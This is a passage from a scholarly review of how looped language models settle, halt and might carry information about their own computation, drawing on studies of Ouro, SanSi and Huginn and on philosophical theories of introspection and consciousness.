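When a looped model writes freely, most of its token choices stop changing very early. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) followed eight looped models loop by loop on mathematics problems, sums, and harmful and harmless requests. They count a token as decided at the first loop after which the model's top choice never changes. In the four Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the models' answers were decided at the first loop. Huginn settled much more gradually, with 33% of its tokens decided after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

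Ouro's gate responded much later. The top choice stopped changing 3.2 to 4.1 loops before the gate's output rose above one half and stayed there.

The measurement makes this delay look more wasteful than it is. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, two more than in its training, and looked at the gate's individual outputs instead of the running total that Ouro's own rule uses. If the gate output 0.3 after every loop, no single output would reach 0.5, but the running total would pass it at the second loop (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Also, a top choice can be identified as final only in hindsight.

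The gate may be doing what its training rewarded. If another loop raises the probability of the correct word from 60% to 90%, the top choice stays the same but the prediction error falls from 0.51 to 0.11, so the gate should favor continuing. In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predictions came after the top choice was final. If a program always writes the most likely word, these later changes don't affect the word it writes at that position. But the model uses the states of earlier words to produce later ones, so stopping early could affect the rest of the text, which the researchers did not test.

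The states themselves followed yet another schedule. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last few steps were, on average, less than a quarter as long as its first few. By this measure, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in Ouro's larger base model but only 10% to 19% in the smaller one, although most tokens were decided after one loop in both. In Huginn, at least 98% of tokens settled, but the top choice changed about 1.5 times per token along the way.

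### Whether harder inputs take longer

Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no sign that harder problems take longer to settle, as they usually should if settling time reflects how a computation is going. Between the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH benchmark, the number of times the top choice changed differed by less than 0.08 per token in every model, and the share of settled tokens differed by less than three percentage points. The loop at which the gate's output peaked rose by only 0.08 in the smaller base Ouro model and stayed flat in the other Ouro models. The one exception was Huginn on sums, where the top choice changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

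Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, found that a model built on the smaller Ouro took more loops to settle on an answer when the item was harder. The model, SanSi, chooses among listed options without writing any text. It runs for eight loops, and its training scored the answer after each one. They tested it on 10,027 items from 59 sources and measured difficulty by how many of three ordinary, single-pass models got an item right. On items that had a correct answer, SanSi's answer settled after an average of 1.4 loops when all three models were right, 2.4 when two were, and 3.0 when only one was.

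On items that none of the three models solved, the average fell slightly, to 2.8. SanSi kept its first answer on 39% of these items and ended up right on only about 20% of them. So on many of the hardest items, it settles quickly on a wrong answer, as the puzzle solvers do.

Ouro's gate also let the model run longer on harder items, even though Gan and colleagues kept the gate's weights fixed while training the rest of the model. With q at 0.5, the model stopped after an average of 4.2 loops on items that all three models solved and 4.9 on those that only one solved. The effect was much larger on artificial puzzles in which each person says that another tells the truth or lies. After training on chains of up to eight steps, the model stopped after an average of 3.6 loops on one-step chains, 6.5 on eight-step chains and 7.7 on sixteen-step chains. Longer chains also make longer texts, so the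 gate may have responded partly to text length.

Popescu and colleagues trained arithmetic networks without gates, and their results agree with SanSi's about the predictions. With equal loss weights, the rank correlation between the number of operations and the network's uncertainty was 1.00. The correlation with the movement of the hidden state was only 0.35 and varied widely between training runs. A correlation of 1.00 suggests that these figures compare averages for each number of operations, so they probably overstate how well either signal would identify a single hard expression.

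Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict, the most obvious being the unit of measurement. Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over every token of a written solution, and many of those tokens, such as copied numbers and connecting words, are easy to predict however hard the problem is. Suppose five tokens in a 200-token solution depend on a hard step, and the top choice changes two extra times at each. The average rises by 10/200, or 0.05, which is within the range the researchers describe as flat. SanSi makes a single decision per item, so no easy tokens dilute the effect.

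The tasks also differ in where a model can do extra work. A model that writes out a solution can respond to a harder problem by writing more steps, each of which may be no harder than the steps for an easier problem. SanSi can't write anything, so it has to do all the work in its loops.

The studies also define difficulty differently. MATH's levels come from people's ratings of competition problems, while Gan and colleagues used the failures of other language models, which are probably a better guide to what is hard for a language model. The number of changes also doesn't measure settling time, because an answer that changes once at the second loop gets the same count as one that changes once at the seventh.

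Training changes how a model uses its loops. The Ouro model that SanSi was fine-tuned from peaked at 47.9% accuracy on the test items after four loops and fell to 43.5% after eight, while SanSi reached 72.0% after eight. When Gan and colleagues trained a version only on the answer after the last loop, it changed 58% of its answers between the first and second loops, twice as many as SanSi did. So two models with the same architecture can settle at very different times on the same items.

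Dilution is probably not the full explanation. Answers to simple sums should be short, so the calculation should affect a larger share of their tokens, yet Huginn was the only model whose top choice changed more often as the numbers got longer. Researchers could test the explanations by giving the original Ouro and SanSi the same problems, forbidding written steps, and measuring settling only at the token that gives the answer.

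### Settling time and the chance of being right

In SanSi, an answer that settles late is much less likely to be correct.

| Loop at which the answer settled | Share of items | Right at loop 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never changed) | 56.7% | 82.2% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 68.7% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 60.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 50.7% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 43.6% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 44.1% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 35.6% |

Answers in the last row changed at the final loop, so some might have changed again if the model had continued. Difficulty also explains part of the pattern, as it does with human decision times, because answers to hard items settle later and are more often wrong.

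Settling time predicted correctness less well than confidence did. On the 8,879 items with a single correct option, the loop at which the answer settled distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.795 for the model's confidence after the last loop.

Both signals fail on errors that the model makes in the first loop and never changes. SanSi gave the same wrong answer after every loop on 9.5% of these items, with an average final confidence of 0.782. Its average confidence was lower, at 0.763, when it changed its answer and ended up right.

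Confidence was the better predictor of correctness but a poor guide to when to stop. Gan and colleagues simulated several stopping rules using the probabilities after each loop.

| Stopping rule | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always four loops | 4.0 | 71.6% |
| Confidence reaches 0.90 | 4.8 | 70.9% |
| KL divergence below 0.005 | 4.4 | 71.8% |
| Ouro's gate, q = 0.5 | 4.5 | 72.0% |
| Always eight loops | 8.0 | 72.0% |

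The confidence rule did worse than always running four loops, and no other confidence threshold beat a fixed number of loops either. The gate matched the accuracy of running all eight loops while using 44% fewer loops. Its lead over the divergence rule is small, and their order could easily reverse in another model.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the arithmetic networks, where confidence rules did best. This is probably because those networks could eventually solve almost every expression, so low confidence usually meant they hadn't finished. SanSi gets more than a quarter of its items wrong, and on some its confidence never becomes high. A confidence rule runs all eight loops on those items, although from about the fifth loop on, further loops spoil as many answers as they correct. The divergence rule can stop when an answer is uncertain but no longer changing, and the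 gate can stop when another loop seems unlikely to help.

### When further loops spoil the answer

Extra loops can lower a model's accuracy. In SanSi, 11.7% of the items with a correct answer were right after some loop but wrong after the eighth. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how accurately the smaller base Ouro model predicted the next word of mathematics problems after each loop. Its accuracy was 60.5% at the best loop but 58.0% after six loops, two more than it was trained with. In a version of that model with extra training in reasoning, 9.1% of predictions were right after the first loop but wrong after the sixth, while 7.0% changed from wrong to right.

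*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) describes a larger effect in a 27-billion-parameter model. At each layer, this model mixes a little of the previous token's state into the current token's state. It can also repeat the whole stack of layers before writing each token, but its training did not include such repeats. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it answered 109 correctly with one pass per token. With four passes per token, it answered 85 correctly, losing 36 of the original 109 and gaining 12 others.

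The right number of passes therefore depends on the question. In a separate evaluation, Aviss used the answer key to pick the best number of passes, from one to four, for each question, and the number of questions solved rose to 121. This is an upper limit, since a model in use has no answer key.

The model has no halting unit, and it makes no predictions between passes, so it can't use a rule like Huginn's. Aviss instead trained a probe on the state at the first token of the answer to predict whether extra passes on all the later tokens would spoil the final answer. This target differs from settling, from whether another loop would improve the next word, which Ouro's gate learned to predict, and from whether the current grid was right, which HRM's halting head learned to predict. Aviss reports that the state at the first token already predicts whether more computation will spoil the answer,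 and suggests that such a probe could choose the number of passes without waiting for any text.

The probe probably doesn't detect the size of the change between passes, because at the first token the second pass changed the state substantially and by a similar amount on all 198 questions. On average, 64% of the 1,024 most active components after one pass were still among the most active after two, with a standard deviation of four percentage points.

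The probe also predicts before the model has written any of its solution, so its prediction can reflect only how the model has processed the question. It may have learned to recognize the kinds of questions on which repeated passes tend to fail. Comparing the probe with a classifier that receives only the question's text would show how much the prediction depends on the model's own computation.

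## Whether the network has the information or only an observer does

The probe that Aviss trained shows that a model's state can contain information about how the computation will turn out, but not that anything in the model uses it. The statement that a network has information about its own state can mean four different things:

1. A signal in the network *carries* information about the state, or about how the computation is going.
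2. Some part of the network *reads* the signal.
3. The reading changes what the network does, so the network *uses* the signal.
4. The network can use the signal for more than one purpose, for example to stop, to express doubt and to *report* on itself.

A car's fuel gauge carries information about the tank even when nobody is in the car. A driver who looks at the gauge reads that information, and a driver who then stops for petrol uses it. A driver who can also tell a passenger how far the car will get uses it in more than one way. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

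### Carrying information

The fuel gauge is one of the examples that the philosopher Fred Dretske used to explain what information is. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. The gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes this certain.

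Dretske requires certainty for several reasons. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made each of two facts 91% likely would carry the information that each was true. But it might not carry the information that both were true, since two independent facts would both be true only 83% of the time. Copying could also lose information, because if C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only 83% likely. In *Probability and information*, Suppes considers the requirement a mistake, though not one that ruins the rest of the theory.

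By this standard, the loop at which SanSi's answer settles never carries the information that the answer is right, because even answers that settled at the first loop were wrong 18% of the time. Dretske lets us ignore some possibilities, such as a weakened spring in a meter, but SanSi makes its mistakes while working normally. Such signals better fit a weaker standard, under which a signal carries information about a fact if it depends regularly on the fact and so changes the fact's probability.

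Two parts of Dretske's account still apply. First, the information a signal carries depends on what the receiver already knows. In the one-variable example, a settling time of 51 updates indicates a slope of 0.9 only to someone who knows the tolerance and roughly where the state started. Second, information exists whether or not anyone can extract it, so it takes very little for a network to carry information about itself.

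In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that an observer can detect a change in a network's state better than chance even when the network is untrained. They gave a language model nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to its activity while it processed one of them. They then trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the state at the end of the prompt, and also asked the model. When the model's weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels.

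| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model could not report the information, even though its state carried it in a form that was easy to extract. The released model usually could report it, but Rubin and colleagues point out that it may not have used the same features as the probe. A failure to report can also depend on the details of the test. When they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

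### What reading adds

In an example from Dretske, a friend always announces herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The person inside recognizes her from this pattern, which carries the information that she has arrived. The knocks also frighten away a fly, but the fly does not respond to that information, because any equally loud knocking would have had the same effect.

The same distinction applies to halting units. A unit uses information about settling only if the features of the state that indicate settling are the ones that change its output. If it instead responds to a countdown that usually ends when the state settles, its output will still correlate with settling.

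If settling and the countdown end together in every run, we can't tell these cases apart. Dretske describes a similar problem with a child learning the concept of water. Every sample of water also contains oxygen atoms, so the child's correct responses don't show which of the two she has learned to detect. We can find out by showing her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. Similarly, we can test a halting unit with a run in which the state settles earlier or later than usual while everything else the unit might respond to stays the same.

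Many philosophers also hold that a system must use information in order to represent anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's version of this requirement, on which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information in that pattern to do the task. For Dretske, learning can also give an internal structure the role of carrying a certain kind of information. The structure can then fail in that role, as when a child who has learned what birds are calls an airplane a bird. HRM's halting head can be mistaken in this way, because training gave it the role of indicating whether the grid is correct and it sometimes signals a stop on a wrong one, whereas a residual by itself has no such role and so cannot be mistaken.

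### Predicting Ouro's mistakes from its first 48 tokens

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether a probe could predict from a looped model's states, before the model answered, whether its answer would be right. The model, a version of the larger Ouro with extra reinforcement learning, answered artificial logic questions. Each question listed a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe received the states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the tokens.

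In an earlier test, the probe used everything up to the line that announced the final answer. In one audited set of answers, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore ran a new test on the first 48 tokens the model wrote, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. The probe distinguished answers that would be right from those that would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote.

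The probe could have done this by recognizing hard questions, which the model gets wrong more often. Kirin tested this on 1,164 new questions, all with relatively long proofs. The probe's AUROC was 0.683, and a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules, reached 0.681. Combining the probe with the baseline gave 0.734. The 95% interval for this 0.053 increase over the baseline is −0.006 to 0.109, so the probe may add nothing to the baseline.

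Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty.

The probe may have been detecting how early an answer stated its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. SanSi's early-settling answers, by contrast, were more often right, but the two measures differ. SanSi's settling time counts loops and compares different questions, whereas Kirin's measure counts written tokens and compares answers to the same question.

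An observer who never saw the hidden states could have made many of the same predictions. Kirin trained another language model, DeBERTa, on the text of the question and the same 48 tokens. On the first set of questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.770, about the same as the probe. But when Kirin labeled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe reached 0.777. On the second set, DeBERTa ranked the right answer higher in 72% of the 73 pairs. So if Ouro does respond to signs that an answer is going wrong, it might be getting them from its own text, which it processes like any other text.

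The result may also be specific to these questions and this model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on a closely related version of Ouro, and neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

### What moving the needle can show

Kirin could use the hidden states to choose which finished answers to trust. A probe read everything up to the final-answer line, and of the 70% of answers it scored highest, 92.6% were right. Simple features such as length and token confidence gave 88.4%. In this case, though, it was Kirin that used the information.

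Attempts to improve the model's own answers did not work. Kirin used seven methods to choose directions that should have moved the state toward success, but adding them to the state brought no consistent improvement. In a small test, disturbing the state and letting the model continue scored 61%, against 75% for ordinary sampling. Giving more loops to questions that a probe marked as hard never clearly beat distributing the same number of loops at random. Ouro's own exit gate clearly beat random distribution at only one of 19 loop budgets.

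Kirin compares the signals to a fuel gauge, since pushing the needle does not fill the tank. But if someone moved the needle to empty, a driver who relied on the gauge would still stop for petrol, even though the car would be no more economical. These failures are therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't read the signals. To find out whether Ouro reads them, we would need to test whether moving them makes the model check its work or express doubt, not just whether it gets more answers right. The directions also came from older probes, not from the one that used the first 48 tokens.

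Kirin calls the information *operational proto-introspection*, "operational" because the definition depends on what a probe can extract, and "proto" because the information is at most a precursor of introspection. Kirin says explicitly that nothing in the study shows that the model accesses this information. This is correct, because the experiments show only that the states carry information about success.

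### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about how much a language model must do, beyond carrying information about itself, to count as introspecting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes an undemanding definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

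Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. They asked a version of Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a high temperature, the model wrote an odd, whimsical sentence and inferred from that sentence that the temperature was high. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the model's judgment.

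Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would also cover a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever. They require a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that needs the same computation or less. In their experiments, four models asked for a "crazy" sentence almost always reported a high sampling temperature, even when the setting was low. The models also judged their own temperature no better than one another's.

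Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: if the state had been different, the description would have been too.
- *Internality*: the influence does not pass through the text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model first represents the fact that it is in the state, instead of just putting the state into words.

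The last condition excludes a model that says it is thinking about love only because something is pushing it to produce the word "love". Lindsey tested several versions of Claude by adding the activity pattern for a concept and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives their false alarm rate as about 0%. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments are only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

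| Requirement | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct information | Yes | Yes, and more reliable than an equally cheap outsider's | Yes |
| Information may come from the model's own text | Yes | Only if an outsider could not do as well | No |
| A representation of the state as a state | No | No | Yes |
| A report in words | Yes | No | Yes, though introspection without one is possible |

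The disagreement about text matters for Kirin's study. If Ouro detected its own haste by processing what it had written and then reported it correctly, Comșa and Shanahan could call this introspection. Lindsey could not, and neither could Song and colleagues if an outside reader such as DeBERTa did equally well using no more computation.

Halting units can't report in words, so it matters whether a definition of introspection requires a report. Comșa and Shanahan quote one by Kammerer and Frankish that doesn't. Under this definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behavior. A halting unit comes much closer to meeting this definition than one that requires a report, if its output counts as a representation and the network's states count as mental.

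Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even access that no outsider has would not be enough for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the state vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very accurate without representing the state as a state. A residual rule that printed "I have settled" would be very similar. Singh and colleagues also found that four models often mistook the effects of an unusual prompt for an injected thought, which suggests that the models were detecting anomalies in general.

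### From settling time to a halting unit

The four claims separate signals that can look alike when we only measure correlations.

| Signal | What it carries information about | What reads it | What the reading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling time in the one-variable example | The slope, given the start and the tolerance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Residual in the solver by Movahedi and colleagues | How much the state is still changing | The program around the network | Whether another update runs, and how large a step it takes |
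| Output of a trained halting unit | Whether more updates would help, or whether the answer is right | A stopping procedure | When the run ends |
| Score from Kirin's final-answer probe | Whether the answer is right | The researcher | Which answers the researcher accepts |

Whether the residual rule gives the solver information about itself depends on whether the surrounding program counts as part of the solver. If it does, the solver reads and uses its own residual. If the solver is only the trained network, the program is an outside observer that controls the run.

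A halting unit is easier to count as part of the network, because it has trained weights and reads the state directly. But a finished model can compute the unit's output without using it, since a separate procedure has to act on that output. With Ouro's default threshold, the model never stops early, so the exit probability its gate computes has no effect. If a user lowers the threshold, the same gate can stop the model early, with no change to the weights.

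When a halting unit does control stopping, the network reads and uses the signal, but usually only for that purpose. The signal does not go back into the loop, so the rest of the network can't use it to try a different method or to tell a user that the answer is doubtful. (ACT is a partial exception, because its halting outputs also weight the state that the network carries forward.)

### Whether one use is enough

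Suppose an engineer connects a halting unit's output to a display that reads "nearly done" when the output is high. The signal now has two uses, but neither the unit nor its relation to the network's state has changed. If the network has information about its state with the display connected, it seems to have had that information before. On this view, a single use is enough for the network to have the information, and the number of uses shows how widely it is available. The output's connection to stopping is also not accidental, because training created it based on what the output indicates about the computation.

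The opposing argument is that a signal with one fixed use may be an instruction rather than a description. If the signal can only end the run, "stop" and "more updates would not help" have the same effect. Adding the display would reveal the difference. For the network whose state approaches 2 while its target is 3, a penalty of 1 per update makes it best to stop after two updates, when the state is 1.5 and a quarter of the original distance to the fixed point remains. The display would show "nearly done" because of the penalty, not because the state had almost settled. Similarly, the best PonderNet output for a settled state depends on the prior.

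The second argument is right that adding a use can reveal what a signal is about, and that a single use often can't. But this is a problem of evidence, and it doesn't show that a signal needs several uses to be about the state. HRM's halting head is a better candidate for a description than an ACT unit, because its target is whether the answer is correct, with no penalty for computation. Ren and Liu could therefore use its stop signal to discard doubtful runs, but they chose this second use themselves, and the network had no means of doing so.

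One use is enough to say that a network, and not only an observer, has some information about its computation, provided that the relevant features of the state drive the signal. One use does not amount to a report, so it does not meet the definitions by Comșa and Shanahan and by Lindsey. It would meet the definition by Song and colleagues only if no outside method did as well with no more computation. Whether one could depends on what the outside observer is allowed to see, because anyone with access to the state could copy a halting unit's single linear layer.

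### Changing the speed without changing the destination

To find out whether a network responds to how fast it settles, researchers could change the speed while leaving the final state alone, and see whether stopping, confidence or reports change too. One way to do this is to mix the old and new states, as Movahedi and colleagues do, which leaves the fixed points where they are:

new state = (1 − m)h + mF(h, x)

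In the one-variable example, setting m to 0.5 changes the update from 0.5h + 1 to 0.75h + 0.5. The state still approaches 2, but takes 19 updates instead of 8 to come within 0.01 of it. Setting m to 1.5 changes the update to 0.25h + 1.5, and the state takes 4 updates.

This is too crude for testing a halting unit, because it would also slow a countdown. If part of the state normally falls by 1 per update, it falls by only 0.5 when m is 0.5. The unit would therefore stop the network later whether it read the countdown or settling.

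Park and Rusch removed the slow oscillation near the solution without changing the decoded answer, which suggests a more precise test. Researchers could look for a similar oscillation in a solver with a trained halting head, then shorten or prolong it without changing any countdown. If the head responds to settling, its output should rise earlier when the oscillation is shorter and later when it is longer. If the head responds to a countdown or to whether the answer is correct, the timing should hardly change. Researchers could also make changes of the same size in other directions to check whether any disturbance shifts the timing.

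Confidence and reports are harder to test because they may come after the network has settled. By then, how fast it settled can affect them only if the system has kept a trace of that speed. The experiment with reversed dots suggests that people may well keep such a trace.

Ouro could also keep a trace. When a transformer processes a new token, it reads vectors that it stored while processing earlier ones. According to Kirin, Ouro stores a separate entry for each of its 48 layers on each of its four loops, or 192 per token. When Ouro processes later tokens, it can therefore use information about how an earlier token's state changed from loop to loop, as well as its final state.

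Researchers could use this to change the path without changing the answer. At the token where Ouro gives its answer, they could move the states after the first two loops closer to the final state or further from it, then restore the original state before the last loop. The last loop and the answer would stay the same, and only the stored entries from earlier loops would differ. The researchers could then ask the model how confident it is, or whether it reached its answer early or late. A model that runs more loops and stores entries from all of them would be a better subject, because four loops leave little room for differences in speed.

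This design would prevent the model from relying on the question or its own text, because both would be identical in the fast and slow runs. A text reader such as DeBERTa could only guess. The design would therefore meet Lindsey's requirement of internality. Deleting the entries stored in earlier loops would test whether the model's reports depend on them. Kirin cites a finding by Ouro's designers that the smaller model loses almost no accuracy if it keeps only the entries from the last loop. If the model's reports no longer differed between fast and slow runs after the deletion, the earlier entries must have been the source of the difference.

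The model might still be detecting only that something unusual had happened, as Singh and colleagues suspect in other experiments. To check, researchers could include runs with equally large disturbances that do not change how quickly the state approaches its destination. If the model also labeled those runs slow, its labels would not be measuring speed.

Even if stopping, confidence and reports all followed the speed of settling, three separate mechanisms might be responsible. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation for the results with injected thoughts is a collection of narrow mechanisms. To test this, researchers could disable the part of the network that appears to detect the speed. If all three effects disappeared together while the model's other abilities survived, that would be good evidence that the network uses a single measure of its own progress for all three.

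## Same-order awareness or a separate monitor

Suppose experiments showed that a network uses a single measure of its progress to stop, to express doubt and to report on itself. The measure could be part of the state it tracks or the output of a separate monitor. Philosophers disagree about a similar question in people. Someone who consciously sees a tree is usually also aware of seeing it, and this awareness could be part of the experience or a second mental state about it.

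The philosophers' theories concern mental states, and a network's activity may not be mental. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, discusses the objection that a person can represent a stone's internal state without making the stone conscious. Defenders of higher-order theories often reply that representing a state can make it conscious only if the state is mental. So comparing a network with these theories can show whether it has the structure they require, but not whether its states are mental.

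### What makes the awareness part of the state

Kriegel sets out an argument that the two families share. If people are completely unaware of a mental state, it is unconscious, so they must be aware of all their conscious states. Being aware of something involves representing it, so a conscious state requires a representation of that state. Dretske rejects the first step because he thinks a state can be conscious even if the person is not aware of it.

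Representing a mental state is not enough to make it conscious, though. Someone may learn from a therapist that they are angry with their mother, and believe it, while the anger stays unconscious. The theories differ over what else is needed.

On a higher-order theory, a mental state and the representation of it are independent, so either could occur without the other. On a same-order theory, the relation between them is *constitutive*. For example, they may be the same state, or one may be part of the other. In the simplest version, the conscious state represents itself. Kriegel sees a difficulty with this, because standard accounts of representation require a causal link between a representation and its object, and a state cannot cause itself.

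The difficulty is smaller if a conscious state has two parts, one of which represents the other. But then the theory may differ from a higher-order theory only in wording, since both require the same two things and the same-order theory just calls the pair conscious. Kriegel therefore distinguishes sums from complexes. A *sum* lasts as long as its parts do, but a *complex* also needs its parts to be connected in a certain way, so it can cease to exist while every part survives, as a molecule does when its atoms separate.

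In Kriegel's own theory, a conscious state is a complex of a first-order state and the awareness of it. A real psychological process connects the two by merging their contents, much as the brain merges the color and the sound of a passing car. The merged state should have effects that the two parts would not have if they merely occurred together, so experiments could in principle detect whether they had merged.

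Robert Van Gulick also relies on integration, but across much more of the mind. *Consciousness and Self-awareness* (2022) combines his higher-order theory with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech. In the combined theory, self-awareness is an implicit feature of the globally integrated state.

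Rocco Gennaro holds that a conscious state contains a first-order state and an unconscious thought about it. Kriegel reads this as a sum, whose two parts are united only by our decision to treat them as one state. Gennaro replies that they form a complex, united by more than our decision. The disagreement matters for halting units because, if a decision were enough, we could turn any monitor into same-order awareness by counting it and what it monitors as one state.

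*Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2008) explains conscious states by higher-order states that represent a person as being in them. In David Rosenthal's version, these higher-order states are thoughts, distinct from the states they are about. The thought must not seem to the person to come from an inference, so someone who concludes from sleeping badly that they must be anxious does not thereby become consciously anxious. The thought also doesn't need to change the state. As Kriegel stresses, the theory identifies being conscious with having such a thought about the state, not with a further effect of the thought.

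In Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, the separate part is a later mechanism with a simpler task. It distinguishes sensory activity that reliably reflects the world at that moment from noise or imagination, without having to repeat what the activity represents. A perception is conscious when the mechanism classifies the activity as reliable.

### Four designs put to the theories

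The networks in earlier sections suggest four layouts. In the formulas, p is a single signal, g is the state of a second network, and F and G are update rules.

| Design | What the system computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settling with no reader | h(t+1) = F(h(t), x) | A Hopfield memory |
| Linear halting unit | The same, plus p(t) = σ(W h(t) + b) | Ouro's exit gate |
| Second network | The same, plus g(t+1) = G(g(t), h(t)) | The confidence network in the model of waiting rats |
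| Signal fed back | h(t+1) = F(h(t), p(t), x) | Confidence neurons that send signals back to the competing populations |

Settling with no reader is neither same-order awareness nor a monitor under any of the five theories, because nothing represents the network's state. The next table applies each theory's criteria to the other three designs.

| Theory | Linear halting unit | Second network | Signal fed back |
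|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegel | Monitor, since no contents merge | Monitor, since no contents merge | Same-order if the signal merges with the rest of the state |
| Van Gulick | Monitor, since only the stopping procedure gets the signal | Monitor, unless both networks join one global state | Same-order if the merged state is available throughout the system |
| Gennaro, read as a sum | Same-order if we draw the boundary widely | Same-order if we draw the boundary widely | Same-order |
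| Gennaro, read as a complex | Probably a monitor | Probably a monitor | Same-order if the connection is of the right kind |
| Rosenthal | Monitor, but with no thought | Monitor, with a thought only if the second network can have one | Monitor, and the feedback makes no difference |
| Lau | Monitor, if it judges whether the activity is reliable | Monitor, and the closest fit | Monitor, and the feedback makes no difference |

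A linear halting unit that merely follows a countdown, whatever happens to the answer, is neither a monitor nor a form of awareness.

Rosenthal's theory requires a thought that one is in a certain state, and the number between 0 and 1 that HRM's halting head outputs falls far short of that. Lau's theory requires less, a judgment of whether activity is trustworthy. The halting head comes fairly close to this, because it learned to estimate whether the current grid is right.

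A second network can do more than a linear unit because it has its own state. In the model of waiting rats, the winning confidence population could stay active after the first network had changed. But the second network sends nothing back to the first, so the choice and the confidence in it remain in separate states.

Feeding a signal back makes same-order awareness possible but doesn't guarantee it. In Lewenstein and Nowak's memory network, the control mechanism raises the noise when a pattern seems unfamiliar. This changes the later states considerably, but no unit's activity comes to represent the pattern as unfamiliar. A Sudoku solver would come much closer to what Kriegel means by merging if its state held a digit and a level of doubt for every cell, and its updates revised the most doubtful digits first, because the digit and the doubt would then work together in each update.

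Something like this may be useful for any system that combines information from several sources. Shea and Frith argue in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* that a global workspace can function well only if the representations it broadcasts include a metacognitive component. Suppose a system estimates by sight that a bird is 10 degrees to the left and by hearing that it is 20, with typical errors of 1 and 3 degrees. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its typical error gives 11 degrees. Without the errors, the system might average the two positions and get 15. If it broadcast the error estimates along with the positions, the broadcast state would go a long way toward meeting Van Gulick's conditions.

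### Whether the boundary is a matter of description

The main reason to call a halting unit a monitor is that it reads the network's state without being part of it. But one could reply that the boundary of the state depends on how we choose to describe the network. If we counted the unit's output among the activities that make up the state, the unit would be part of the state too.

Whether a reader's output is part of the process is more than a matter of description, because an intervention can test it. Suppose one system updates h to 0.5h + 1 and has a reader that outputs p = h/2. A second system has the same reader but updates h to 0.3h + 0.4p + 1. Since p is always half of h, both systems start from 0 and go through the same values, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, so someone who only watched them run could not tell them apart. But if we set p to 0 when h is 1, the next h is still 1.5 in the first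 system and 1.3 in the second. The reader's output is therefore part of the process only in the second system.

This matches the definition of a state as the activities that an update takes as input. By this definition, the signal in the fourth design is part of the state. The output of an ordinary halting unit is not, because it affects whether there is a next state but not what that state would be.

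The system can still be described in more than one way, because Kriegel's test for a complex is easy to pass. If we disconnect a halting unit from its loop and connect it to a different run, both parts survive but the system can no longer stop at the right time, so the original whole was a complex. A thermostat and a heater form a complex in the same way. The requirement that two contents merge into one excludes such cases, but merging is much harder to test for in a network than a broken connection.

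### Signals that arrive late

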